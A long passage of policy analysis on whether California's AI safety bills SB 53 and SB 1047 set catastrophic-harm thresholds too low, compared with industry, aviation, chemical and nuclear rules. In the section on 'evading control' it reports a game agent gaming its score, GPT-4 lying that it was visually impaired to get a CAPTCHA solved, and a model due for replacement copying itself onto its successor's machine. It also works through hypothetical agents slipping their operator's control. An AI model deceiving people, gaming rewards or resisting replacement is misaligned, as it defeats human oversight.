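If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's casualty figure is about 40 times SB 53's and its damage figure is 200 times SB 53's. The second ratio somewhat overstates the difference, because economic damage includes losses that SB 53 leaves out, such as lost business. OpenAI's two figures are also further from equivalent than California's. At the current value of a statistical life, $200 billion is equivalent to about 14,000 deaths, seven times the casualty figure of 2,000.

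This gap is the best evidence that the statutory figures are low for a law about catastrophe, since OpenAI, a leading developer, chose much higher numbers for the dangers it takes most seriously. But the evidence is limited. On a natural reading, an attack that killed 1,500 people would not count as severe harm under OpenAI's policy, and few legislators would defend a safety law that did not cover it. A company can also reserve a term for the worst cases and handle smaller harms under its other policies, whereas a statute that did the same would leave the smaller harms to whatever other law applied.

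In a 2025 paper quoted in the same review, Google DeepMind researchers declined to set a numerical threshold for severe harm but excluded "any harm that happens regularly", such as a self-driving car crash, because fatal crashes happen regularly with human drivers. Of everything the developers have published on severity, this comes closest to the objection that the thresholds capture ordinary accidents. But regularity is a poor test of size, because airliner crashes with more than fifty deaths happen regularly, about once a year, and people still regard each one as a disaster. The researchers added that society should decide which harms are severe, and a statutory threshold is one way to do that.

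Most developers are vaguer than either company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many policies relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The industry therefore has no shared definition that a legislature could have adopted in place of its own. Its complaint that the bills are vague also looks rather selective, given how vague many of its own policies are.

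### Severity without probability

Whether a risk is acceptable depends on its likelihood as well as its severity. People fly in aircraft that could kill several hundred passengers at once, because the chance of that happening on any flight is tiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm, and recommends setting limits on the two together. US aviation rules do this by requiring that a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

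The simplest way to combine a loss's probability and size is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. A 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $1 million a year, while a 1-in-10 yearly chance of a $50 million loss has an expected cost of $5 million a year. The second expected cost is five times as large, although the potential loss is far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold.

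Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply this to cyberattacks. For each type of attack they calculate

expected yearly harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. They then add up the types and subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. What remains is the marginal risk that the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies wanted the law to address.

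The formula shows how AI could do great damage without passing a severity threshold. A model might leave *h* unchanged but raise *N* and *P*, so that criminals carry out many more attacks of the usual size. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a developer whose model could break into a corporate network from start to finish would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 percent of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. This implies added harm of about $67 billion a year with full public access. They describe their inputs as illustrative, and the estimate could be far off. They also point out that their totals are annual, whereas SB 53's figure applies to a single incident. If the $67 billion came from many thousands of separate break-ins, none of them large, SB 53's definition would not cover any of it.

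The $1 billion damage threshold is too high to capture everyday online fraud. According to FBI figures cited in the same paper, the bureau received 859,532 cybercrime complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. It would take more than 50,000 average complaints to reach $1 billion, and SB 53 would count them together only if they formed one incident.

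An official British criterion for industrial accidents also happens to use fifty deaths. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by the Health and Safety Executive in 2001, proposes that the risk of a single accident killing fifty or more people at one major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The criterion is based on the FN-curve, which plots, for each number of deaths *N*, how often an activity might kill at least that many people.

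One point on such a graph doesn't fix the limit for larger or smaller accidents. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which advised inspectors on major chemical hazards and which HSE has since withdrawn, the regulator extended the criterion by assuming that the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable frequency at one site |
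|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year |

The guidance set a second boundary a hundred times lower, below which a risk is broadly acceptable and needs little further work. For fifty deaths, this boundary would be about 1 in 500,000 a year.

These frequencies apply to each site separately, so a country with 1,000 sites exactly at the limit for fifty deaths would expect one such accident every five years. Both supporters and opponents of the industry objection can cite this criterion, because the British regulator considers fifty deaths a loss that society will sometimes accept, but also one serious enough to justify a numerical limit and close control of the site that might cause it.

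HSE based the limit on a political judgment by ministers that the risk from the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not hold for a burst dam or a stadium crush, so the 1 in 5,000 figure can't be assumed to apply to AI models.

Regulators also disagree about whether fifty deaths in one event are worse than fifty separate deaths. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* guidance quotes the view that decisions about safety measures should take account of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". But the withdrawn guidance for inspectors noted that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra mathematical weight, and preferred a plain estimate of expected deaths. If the research is right, fifty separate deaths deserve as much effort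 to prevent as one event that kills fifty, and a severity threshold has no special moral importance. A legislature might still single out large events because courts and insurers can deal with scattered harms one at a time, but a single huge one may overwhelm them.

SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for severity but addresses likelihood only by requiring that a catastrophic risk be foreseeable and material. That would be a strange choice in aviation, but it is easier to defend for AI because, according to Koessler and colleagues, estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide matters on their own. HSE similarly accepts that a cautious regulator dealing with uncertain hazards may sometimes have to pay more attention to consequences than to probability. It also recognises that rules built on worst cases can systematically overestimate risk and impose costs out of proportion to the benefit.

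Raising the severity figure would not remove that danger. A law that covered only losses of $100 billion would still have to separate plausible routes to such a loss from fanciful ones, with even less experience to draw on. Opponents who worry about imaginary disasters should care more about the word "material" than about the dollar figure.

### The word "catastrophic"

The accident data don't fully support the California committee's claim that the threshold captures only the most dire situations, at least for serious injuries. But the bills' sponsors can still reply that an event that kills or badly hurts more than fifty people is grave, whatever a statute calls it, and that a legislature may ask companies to plan against grave events.

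Legislatures have acted on much smaller losses. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on the south coast of England. Within three years Britain had a licensing system for companies that provide adventure activities, even though, as HSE records, the historic risk of death was low and governments normally reserve formal licensing for hazards such as explosives and nuclear installations. Some may think this was an overreaction, but it shows that a government can reasonably regulate an activity after a loss no larger than accidents normally cause.

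There is no agreed threshold for calling an event a "catastrophe." Insurers use the word for events as ordinary as severe thunderstorms. Verisk, which models insurance losses, counts these storms among the natural catastrophes of 2025 and puts their average insured loss at $771 million per event, which is above SB 1047's damage threshold and below SB 53's. People who study threats to human survival use the same word for events that kill a large share of humanity. A critic who has this second meaning in mind will find a threshold of fifty casualties absurdly low, while an insurer might find it unremarkable.

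If the California legislature replaced "catastrophic risk" with "major risk" throughout SB 53 and changed nothing else, every developer would have the same duties, and the complaint that the law mislabels accidents would disappear, so that part of the dispute is about vocabulary. The choice of words still has some political importance, because a bill against catastrophes is easier to pass than a bill against large accidents, and legislators who voted for a bill against catastrophes may have thought it was narrower than it was.

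Changing the name would not settle the rest of the dispute over size. A serious injury would still count as much as a death, and inflation would still reduce the real value of the $1 billion threshold. The choice between a threshold near fifty casualties and one near OpenAI's thousands would also remain. The higher threshold would excuse developers from planning for losses the size of a plane crash or a refinery fire, but also for a poison attack that killed several hundred people.

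## Whether an ordinary accident meets the legal definitions

A loss above the severity threshold counts only if it meets every other part of the legal definition. Under SB 53, an ordinary accident will almost always fall outside the definition, because nothing the model did is on the law's list of harm pathways. SB 1047 had looser wording in two places, and critics had a better case against it than against SB 53.

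### The elements

Because SB 53 defines a risk, a developer has to ask beforehand whether its model could foreseeably contribute to an event of a certain kind. The California Legislature specified that kind closely, and an event belongs to it only if all of these are true:

- The model involved is a frontier model.
- The model did something on the list of harm pathways.
- The developer's building, storing, using or releasing of the model contributed materially to the loss.
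- The loss was more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damaged or lost.
- The loss arose from a single incident.
- None of the exclusions applies.

The risk must also be foreseeable and material, but this does little to exclude ordinary accidents, which are the most foreseeable kind. Crashes, for example, are a known risk for every bus company.

SB 1047 had a similar list, but the version the California Legislature sent to the governor had no single-incident rule and no exclusion for falls in share prices. It also did not limit "damage" to property, so a lawyer could have argued that lost business counted toward the $500 million.

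SB 1047 also covered derivatives of a large model, including unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. A bus manufacturer that built a covered model into its vehicles would have been using a derivative. Oddly, the bill mentioned fine-tuned copies only if someone had spent more than $10 million fine-tuning them. Read literally, this excluded a copy fine-tuned for $1 million unless someone had also combined it with other software, as people who build products from a model nearly always do.

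### Four invented cases

The table shows how both texts apply to four invented cases, one of them at two sizes. Each case assumes that a general-purpose model large enough for both laws to cover contributed materially to the loss, and that no exclusion applies.

| Invented case | SB 1047 (enrolled) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A driving model's error crashes a coach: 20 dead, 40 seriously injured | Covered only if a human who drove that way would have been grossly negligent or worse | Almost certainly not covered |
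| An AI agent misconfigures a refinery's control system: a $1.2 billion fire, nobody hurt | Probably not covered, though the category of comparable harms leaves doubt | Not covered, unless the agent evaded its user's control |
| AI agents steal $600 million from 20,000 people by phishing | Covered | Not covered, because the loss is too small |
| The same agents steal $1.2 billion from 40,000 people | Covered | Covered only if the campaign is a single incident |
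| An autonomous cyberattack on a power grid: 60 dead, $2 billion of equipment destroyed | Covered | Covered |

Both laws cover the grid attack, and SB 53 probably covers neither accident. It is harder to say whether SB 1047 covers the accidents and whether either law covers fraud.

### The bus crash

Suppose an AI model driving a coach misjudges a wet bend and the coach leaves the road, causing 60 casualties. That number exceeds SB 53's threshold, and most people would call it "mass casualties", a term SB 1047 left undefined.

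Under SB 1047, the crash would have had to fit the category for autonomous crime. That category required the model to have acted with limited human oversight and to have done something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. California's Penal Code includes vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, so the category could have covered a fatal crash.

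SB 1047 would probably have covered the worst crashes but not typical ones, because the model's driving would have had to amount to at least gross negligence. Gross negligence means a lack of care so extreme that any reasonable person would have seen the danger to life. Taking a bend at twice the speed limit in fog may well qualify, but taking it slightly too fast is careless at most. A court would have had to judge the model's driving as if a person had been at the wheel, and the bill gave no guidance on how to do that for a system whose state of mind nobody knows how to examine.

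An early version of this category, as summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, covered a model that autonomously did anything "that would be criminal if done by a human". It didn't mention state of mind, so it would have included crimes of ordinary carelessness, but it also required at least $500 million of damage, far more than a bus crash would cause. The final bill narrowed the category by adding the state-of-mind requirement, but also widened it by accepting mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar figure, so a bus crash could qualify for the first time.

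SB 53 lists four crimes: murder, assault, extortion and theft. Manslaughter is not on the list, so even a grossly negligent crash is not covered as manslaughter. A crash could still count as murder in narrow circumstances, because in California a drunk driver who knows the danger and drives anyway can be guilty of murder. But someone would have to show that the model knew it was endangering lives and carried on, which is hard to imagine when it has only misjudged a bend.

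### The plant fire and "comparable" harms

In the second case, a refinery's operator lets an AI agent, a model that can take actions through other software, adjust the plant's control system. The agent sets the wrong pressure limit, causing a fire that destroys $1.2 billion of equipment.

SB 1047's crime category probably excluded an accident caused by a wrong setting. California makes it a crime to burn property recklessly, but recklessness requires knowingly ignoring a risk, so a mistaken setting doesn't qualify. An agent that registered an alarm and suppressed it to finish its task would have been closer to recklessness.

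The bill's last category covered other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity" to the harms listed before it. It did not require them to resemble the listed harms in any other way. A $1.2 billion fire does more than twice the damage of a $500 million cyberattack, so on a literal reading the fire counted, whether or not anyone or anything had behaved criminally.

The literal reading is doubtful for three reasons. Courts usually interpret a catch-all at the end of a list in light of the items before it, which here were weapons, cyberattacks and crimes. The literal reading would also have made the conditions in the crime category pointless, because any severe loss that failed them could have qualified under the catch-all. Finally, a fire confined to one company's site may harm its owner and insurers without being a grave harm to both public safety and security.

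A court would probably have taken the narrower view, but a developer deciding what to test for in 2025 could not have counted on that, and a cautious lawyer would have advised planning for the broader one. This category is the best support in any of the texts for the claim that a catastrophe law reached accidents. The California Chamber of Commerce used phishing as its example when it argued that critical harm was too broad, but a refinery fire would have supported its argument better.

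### Could "evading control" mean a malfunction?

SB 53 has no catch-all, so the plant fire can qualify only under the last pathway, which covers a frontier model "evading the control" of its developer or user. The law doesn't define "evading." If it means any failure to do what people wanted, every serious AI malfunction counts as evading control, and the pathway covers both the fire and the bus crash.

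Parts of the statute support this broad reading. The legislature's findings refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. The first two are malicious uses, so loss of control must be the malfunction. Under the act, courts must also construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

The evidence for a narrower reading is stronger. When the legislature defined the incidents that developers must report, it used a different phrase, "loss of control", and courts tend to assume that different words in one statute have different meanings. In ordinary English, to evade control is to get around it, and a skidding coach does not do that. The July 2025 draft also required developers to describe their tests for three separate sources of risk: malfunctions, misuse and models evading control.

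The September 2025 version of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) draws the same distinction, between a system that does something its designers did not intend and one that gets around people. Its passage on loss of control starts with a program that learned to play a boat-racing video game by circling in a harbour and hitting other boats, which scored more points than finishing the race. The passage then moves "beyond malfunctions" to systems that had shown some ability to evade human oversight. GPT-4 needed a person to solve a puzzle meant to block bots, and falsely told the person that it was a human with impaired vision. Another model, which was due for replacement, copied its own code to the computer meant for its successor.

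On the narrow reading, whether the refinery fire counts depends on what the agent had permission to do. If the agent was allowed to change the pressure limit and chose a bad value, it made an error, and the fire would not count. If the operator had withdrawn that permission and the agent found another way into the control system, it evaded its user's control, and the fire would count. The case is harder if a software fault stops the operator's shutdown command from reaching the agent, which keeps working for another twenty minutes. The operator has lost control, but the agent did nothing to escape it. The narrow reading would not treat this as evasion, though a court that took seriously the instruction to construe the act liberally might disagree.

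### Phishing, and whether many thefts are one incident

The chamber was right that SB 1047 covered automated phishing. Suppose a criminal instructs a set of AI agents to impersonate banks, leaves them running, and collects $600 million from 20,000 victims. The agents act with limited human oversight. Obtaining money by deception is a form of theft, which requires intent, and the loss exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold. The bill did not require the losses to come from a single incident, so they could be added together.

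The chamber's complaint was accurate about the kind of conduct covered, but it did not mention the $500 million minimum, which excluded all but enormous campaigns.

SB 53 sets the damage threshold at $1 billion, so the $600 million campaign falls short. The campaign would be large enough at $1.2 billion, and the law lists "theft by false pretense". The answer would then depend on whether the 40,000 thefts count as "a single incident", a term the statute doesn't define.

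The drafting history suggests that many separate losses usually can't be added together to reach the threshold. The July 2025 draft counted losses from a single incident, "scheme, or course of conduct". A phishing campaign is clearly a scheme, but the legislature removed that word. Courts normally assume that a legislature deletes words for a reason, and the obvious reason here is to stop anyone adding up such losses.

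One can reasonably argue that thefts from many victims form a single incident. Very few thefts by deception take more than $1 billion from one victim, so if each victim is a separate incident, the theft-by-deception part of the pathway covers almost nothing, and courts dislike interpretations that give words no effect. The law also plainly allows one incident to have many victims, since its casualty figure requires more than fifty. The answer probably depends on how closely the thefts are connected in time and method. If the agents trick one employee of a payments company and drain 40,000 accounts overnight, that looks like one incident. Eight months of personal messages to 40,000 people looks like 40,000 incidents, even if the victims lose the same amount.

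The uncertainty limits how far the phishing complaint applies to SB 53. The definition still names the kind of fraud the chamber had in mind, but most real campaigns would be too small or too spread out to meet it.

### The grid attack

Both bills were written for events like the attack on the power grid, and both cover it. But SB 53 would not cover some slightly different events that few people would call accidents.

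Suppose human hackers run the attack. The model finds the weaknesses in the utility's network and writes the code, and a person approves each step. SB 1047 covered this, because it applied to a model that provided "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, so this attack could kill 500 people and still fall outside the definition.

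The law doesn't define "meaningful" either, so it's unclear whether a hacker who checks a screen every hour has provided meaningful oversight. That is more oversight than giving one instruction and going to bed, but less than approving every command. The test makes some sense as a way to separate what the model did from what a person did with it. But it's odd for a safety law to leave a developer with less to plan for when a dangerous person works closely with its model.

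SB 53's dollar threshold also counts only property damage or loss. If the blackout costs businesses $5 billion in lost sales but destroys only $300 million of equipment and goods, it probably falls short of the threshold, because lost sales are not obviously property. The blackout would then have to kill or seriously injure more than fifty people to meet the definition.

### Causes and exclusions

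Accidents usually have several causes. The refinery might have burned because the agent set the limit wrongly and a relief valve was stuck. The legal question is then whether the agent's share is enough.

SB 1047 required that the model "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document that responds to several of the critics' complaints, predicted that judges would often ask whether the developer's act was a "but-for" cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. Under that test, the developer would not be responsible if a gang could have carried out the same attack with a tool it already had. The prediction is plausible, because to enable something is to make it possible, but the bill did not contain the but-for test, and a court could have accepted a weaker causal link.

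SB 53's "materially contribute" looks looser than the causal test in the bill Newsom vetoed, so this part of its definition may be broader. A model could contribute materially to an attack that the gang would have managed without it, by making the work faster or the damage somewhat worse. This makes little difference for accidents, because a model's contribution to a refinery fire doesn't count unless one of the pathways applies.

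The law is also unclear about models that other companies have changed. In September 2025 the chamber and two other trade associations asked for a statement that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the final text does not include one. If a contractor retrained the agent before installing it at the refinery, the original developer would have to argue that its own contribution was no longer material.

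Both laws exclude harm from information that people could get elsewhere, which is how they try to measure marginal risk. The summary of SB 1047 describes the exclusion as keeping out recipes for biological weapons that are "easily googleable". The two versions differ in ways that affect how much they exclude:

- SB 1047 asked whether an ordinary person could reasonably get the information from a source other than a covered model. A small, freely available AI model counted as such a source.
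- SB 53 asks whether the information is public in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Other general-purpose models don't count, however small.

SB 53's version excludes less. If a model combines forty public scientific papers into one set of instructions, those instructions may not be public in a similar form. Both versions apply only to information, so they don't exclude the phishing case, where the harm comes from what the agents do, even though anyone can look up how to write a fraudulent email.

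A reader commenting on the *Guide to SB 1047* wanted to extend the exclusion to anything a human expert could already work out, since people already write computer viruses. That would have exempted much assistance with weapons, because experts know how to make many of them and the danger is in giving their knowledge to people who lack it. The commenter seems to have seen this problem, and suggested limiting the change to cyber risks if the wider version was too frightening.

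The exclusion for other software matters most in accidents. Suppose the agent only summarised the refinery's maintenance records, correctly, and a fault in the plant's own control program started the fire. The model worked in combination with that program but did not materially contribute to the fire, so SB 53 excludes the harm. The main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion adds little beyond making clear that a model's mere presence is not enough to meet the definition.

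### How SB 53's definition changed

Between July and September 2025, the casualty figure in SB 53 fell by half, which broadened the definition, but most of the other changes narrowed it. The July version of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) sets out the bill as it stood on July 8.

| | Draft of July 8, 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Any foundation model from a large developer | Frontier models only |
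| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Losses that count together | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Model able to "conduct or assist in" one | Model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
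| Exclusions | None in the definition | Public information, lawful federal activity, other software; also loss of equity value |

The lower figure and the narrower pathways came in separate rounds of changes with different purposes, which suggests they were not a bargain between supporters and the industry. The committee presented the July amendments, which included the lower figure, as strengthening transparency and accountability. It explained its other major changes at some length, including independent audits, faster incident reporting and a revenue test for developers. It did not explain the halving of the figure, which appears only in the marked-up text, introduced by a sentence about clarifying and technical amendments.

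Most of the narrowing came later, and according to the committee's September analysis, the legislature did it "to address opposition concerns". The changes included refining the definitions, moving the list of dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk, and adding the exclusions. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* describes intense lobbying by large AI companies and last-minute amendments that removed stronger liability and transparency provisions from the California and New York bills.

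The narrowing has a documented reason, but the lower casualty figure does not. Perhaps legislators wanted a stricter figure and nobody objected enough to reverse it. In the committee's excerpt of their September letter, the three trade associations thanked Senator Wiener for meaningful improvements and discussed small developers, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, but did not ask for the figure to go back to 100.

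The July draft referred to an incident "involving a dangerous capability", which it defined as something a model had the capacity to do. The final text refers instead to an incident in which a model actually does one of the listed things. This change rules out an argument someone might have made under the draft, that a capable model's involvement in a fire was enough to meet the definition even if the model never used the dangerous capability.

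The two kinds of change also affect the invented cases differently. The July draft would have covered the $1.2 billion phishing campaign as a scheme, and the grid attack even with human hackers in charge. Halving the casualty figure doesn't bring in either accident, and adds only events with 51 to 100 casualties that already fit a pathway, such as a chemical attack that kills sixty people with a model's expert help.

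### Do the pathways keep accidents out?

Supporters of the bills can answer the accident objection by pointing to the pathways, regardless of the size of the loss. The committee defended each pathway as something that used to require expert knowledge. Crashing a bus or mistyping a pressure limit requires no expertise, so there is no reason for a definition based on that idea to include either.

The text of SB 53 mostly supports this reply. The bus crash does not meet the definition because manslaughter is not on the list of crimes, and the refinery fire does not meet it unless a court treats a malfunction as an evasion. The legislature could remove most of the remaining doubt by defining "evading". The reply is weaker for SB 1047, since a grossly negligent crash fitted the crime category and the catch-all might have covered the fire.

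Phishing is the exception in both, because tricking people out of money doesn't require expertise. The critics were right to single it out, even though the size requirement and, in SB 53, the single-incident rule exclude nearly all of it.

These laws also address smaller harms outside their definitions of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a civil penalty when a violation of the act caused death or bodily harm to even one person, or property harm of any amount. Most of the rules a developer could violate concerned critical harm. But if a developer skipped the required safety tests and, as a result, an agent disrupted a single hospital and one patient died, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold. Opponents who said the bill reached harms of any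 size usually attacked its definition of critical harm, but this clause supported their claim better.

SB 53 has a milder equivalent in its reporting rules. A developer must report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury to even one person. If the driving model stopped responding to its operator and one passenger broke an arm, the developer would probably have to tell the state within 15 days, although the crash would fall far short of a catastrophic risk. The July draft would also have required a report if the loss of control had only damaged property, so a dented bumper could have triggered one, but the legislature later removed property damage from the rule.

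## Whether other technologies are held to the same standard

The objection's third premise, that makers of other general-purpose tools bear no comparable duty, combines two claims. The first is that no other industry faces safety rules over losses as small as fifty casualties. This is false, because US rules on aircraft, chemical plants and cars all apply to smaller losses. The second is that the maker of a general-purpose tool isn't responsible for what a stranger does with it. This is mostly true in lawsuits after a harm, but governments quite often require companies to take precautions against other people's crimes.

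### The motor and the engine

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, made the best-known version of the argument. *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter he wrote to newsletter readers after the California Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024, distinguishes technologies from applications. A technology has many possible uses, and an application is a version of it built to meet a particular need. The electric motor is a technology, while blenders, electric cars, dialysis machines and guided bombs are applications.

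Ng predicts that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use of a motor, they would close or make motors too small to be useful, and the world would lose dialysis machines along with guided bombs. He concludes that regulators should examine applications, because nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by looking at its motor.

Ng mentions SB 1047's $500 million figure, which few other opponents did, but his objection doesn't depend on it. He argues that developers can't ensure that people won't misuse a model. Anyone with a copy of an open model can retrain it to remove its safety training, and people keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a closed model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. But if users can remove a model's safeguards, his remedy of rules for applications won't stop the worst users, and the best time to consider the danger is before the developer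 releases the model.

The largest developers also sell applications. ChatGPT is a finished product that meets particular needs, so it is an application by Ng's definition. OpenAI makes both the product and the model inside it. Ng's distinction works better for a developer that only supplies models for other companies to build on.

Newsom partly agreed with Ng in his veto message, objecting that SB 1047 ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment. A year later, however, he signed SB 53, which also applies to models rather than to particular uses.

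The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies asked legislators to imagine a law for engines above a certain horsepower, a cutoff that represents the bill's compute threshold. Under that law, the designer would have to guarantee that nobody could ever misuse the engine in a dangerous product, and would be automatically liable for any harm, "even if the engine component was not defective".

The words "guarantee" and "automatically" misdescribe the bill. By then it required reasonable care, as the same document later acknowledges, and a developer that took such care and met the other requirements would have owed no penalty. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made a similar claim about a guarantee against misuse, but it addressed an earlier draft with different wording.

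The startup investor Y Combinator made broader claims. According to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*, it said that responsibility should rest with people who abuse AI tools, not with the developers. It also complained of "a standard of product liability no other product in the world suffers from". It was referring to possible jail time for perjury, which is not a form of product liability.

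Andreessen Horowitz made the narrower claim that the technology industry is hardly regulated during development. It argued that rules normally begin to apply when a product reaches consumers, and that even the strictest product-liability law applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product. The firm credited this freedom with much of America's success in technology.

### Rules for smaller losses

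A manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design. The FAA classifies failures by their effects and calls the worst kind a "catastrophic failure condition". Sofema Aviation Services (2023), a training company, defines this as a failure that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. On an ordinary reading, two deaths are enough. Many business jets with fewer than twenty seats must meet this standard, although losing one with everyone aboard would not reach SB 53's casualty figure.

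Such a failure must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *14 CFR 25.4* (2024) defines this to mean that nobody should expect the failure during the whole working life of all airplanes of that type. Engineers use a figure of one in a billion per flight-hour, and the International Federation of Airworthiness explains where it came from:

1. Aircraft systems were causing about four accidents in every 10 million flight-hours.
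2. Aviation authorities set a target of fewer than one in 10 million.
3. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident.
4. Dividing the target equally among them gives each one a limit of one in a billion flight-hours.

Suppose an airliner model has 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet will fly 90 million hours, so a type of failure whose probability is exactly at the limit has about a 9 percent chance of ever happening. This standard is far more demanding than anything in the AI laws, and it applies to a far smaller loss.

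The aviation rules also bear on Ng's claim that safety is a property of applications. The long-standing text of the main rule, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, requires manufacturers to consider components "separately and in relation to other systems". So the FAA agrees with Ng that a component's safety depends partly on what surrounds it, but still requires the component itself to be examined. It also certifies aircraft engines separately, and their makers must show that dangerous failures, such as debris bursting through the casing, are extremely rare. The chamber could reply that an engine maker knows its product will go into an aircraft, whereas an AI developer doesn't know what customers will build.

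Two federal agencies regulate chemical plants using the word "catastrophic", and neither defines it with a number. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) defines a catastrophic release as a major uncontrolled emission, fire or explosion that presents serious danger to employees. The Environmental Protection Agency's definition is nearly the same but refers to danger to public health and the environment. A leak that threatened ten workers could meet OSHA's definition.

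OSHA and EPA chemical safety rules apply to a plant based on how much of a listed chemical it holds. For chlorine, OSHA's threshold is 1,500 pounds and the EPA's is 2,500. A water utility that disinfects drinking water with chlorine may have to study what could go wrong, train its staff and work out how far a worst-case leak would spread, even if it has never had an accident. The AI laws use computing power similarly. Both measures are rough guides to danger that cover some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones.

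Nuclear law uses a casualty figure about a tenth of SB 53's. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, an accident is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" if it releases a certain amount of radiation or contamination and either kills or hospitalises five people outside the site or does $5 million of damage there. The plant's operator can then lose some of its usual defences in court.

Vehicle recall law requires a carmaker to notify owners and fix a defect free of charge if it creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident, even if no one has been hurt. The rules also cover parts suppliers, so when Takata's airbag inflators turned out to spray metal fragments, both Takata and the many carmakers that had used them had to report the defect. More than two dozen people in the United States have died, usually one in each crash, so none of these accidents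 came near fifty casualties.

| Rule | What brings a company under it | Harm the rule addresses |
|---|---|---|
| FAA aircraft certification | Seeking approval for a design | Multiple fatalities |
| OSHA process safety | Holding a listed quantity, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine | Serious danger to employees |
| EPA risk management | Holding a listed quantity, such as 2,500 pounds of chlorine | Danger to public health and the environment |
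| Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | A serious release from a nuclear site | Five people killed or hospitalised, or $5 million of damage, off the site |
| Vehicle recalls | Finding a safety defect | Unreasonable risk of an accident, death or injury |
| SB 53 safety framework | Training a model above the compute line and earning over $500 million | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |

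The AI laws are also less strict than aviation law about requiring permission. Senator Wiener noted in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), addressed to Representative Zoe Lofgren, that his bill required no licence or government clearance, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended licensing to Congress. In that respect the bill was closer to US car regulation, under which manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

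Andreessen Horowitz's point about timing is fair for software but not for industry in general. Aircraft must be certified before they are sold, and the chemical rules apply even to plants that never sell anything to consumers. In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted Newsom's working group as saying that policies on internal use are common for high-risk emerging technologies. Such rules have mostly not applied to software because a program used only inside a company can rarely hurt anyone. That may not be true of a model that its developer runs internally with internet access.

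The firm also wrote that, to its knowledge, software developers had never had to certify the risks of their products to a government under penalty of perjury before selling them. That may well be true, but the practice is common in other industries. A plant owner subject to the EPA's rules must certify that the plant's risk plan is true, accurate and complete to the best of the signer's knowledge, and knowingly lying in the plan is a crime.

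These rules deal mainly with things that fail or leak. They show that governments regulate losses much smaller than fifty casualties, but not that a toolmaker should be held responsible for a criminal's use of its tool.

### Lawsuits over a stranger's misuse

The law on component makers supports opponents. The American Law Institute's summaries of the law, which courts often follow, treat the supplier of a part as liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in building it into a product and doing so made the product defective. In 2012 the California Supreme Court applied a similar rule to a valve maker and a pump maker, and found neither liable for harm from asbestos parts that third parties had made. An engine maker that sells a sound engine and plays no role in the final design is normally not liable, as the chamber said.

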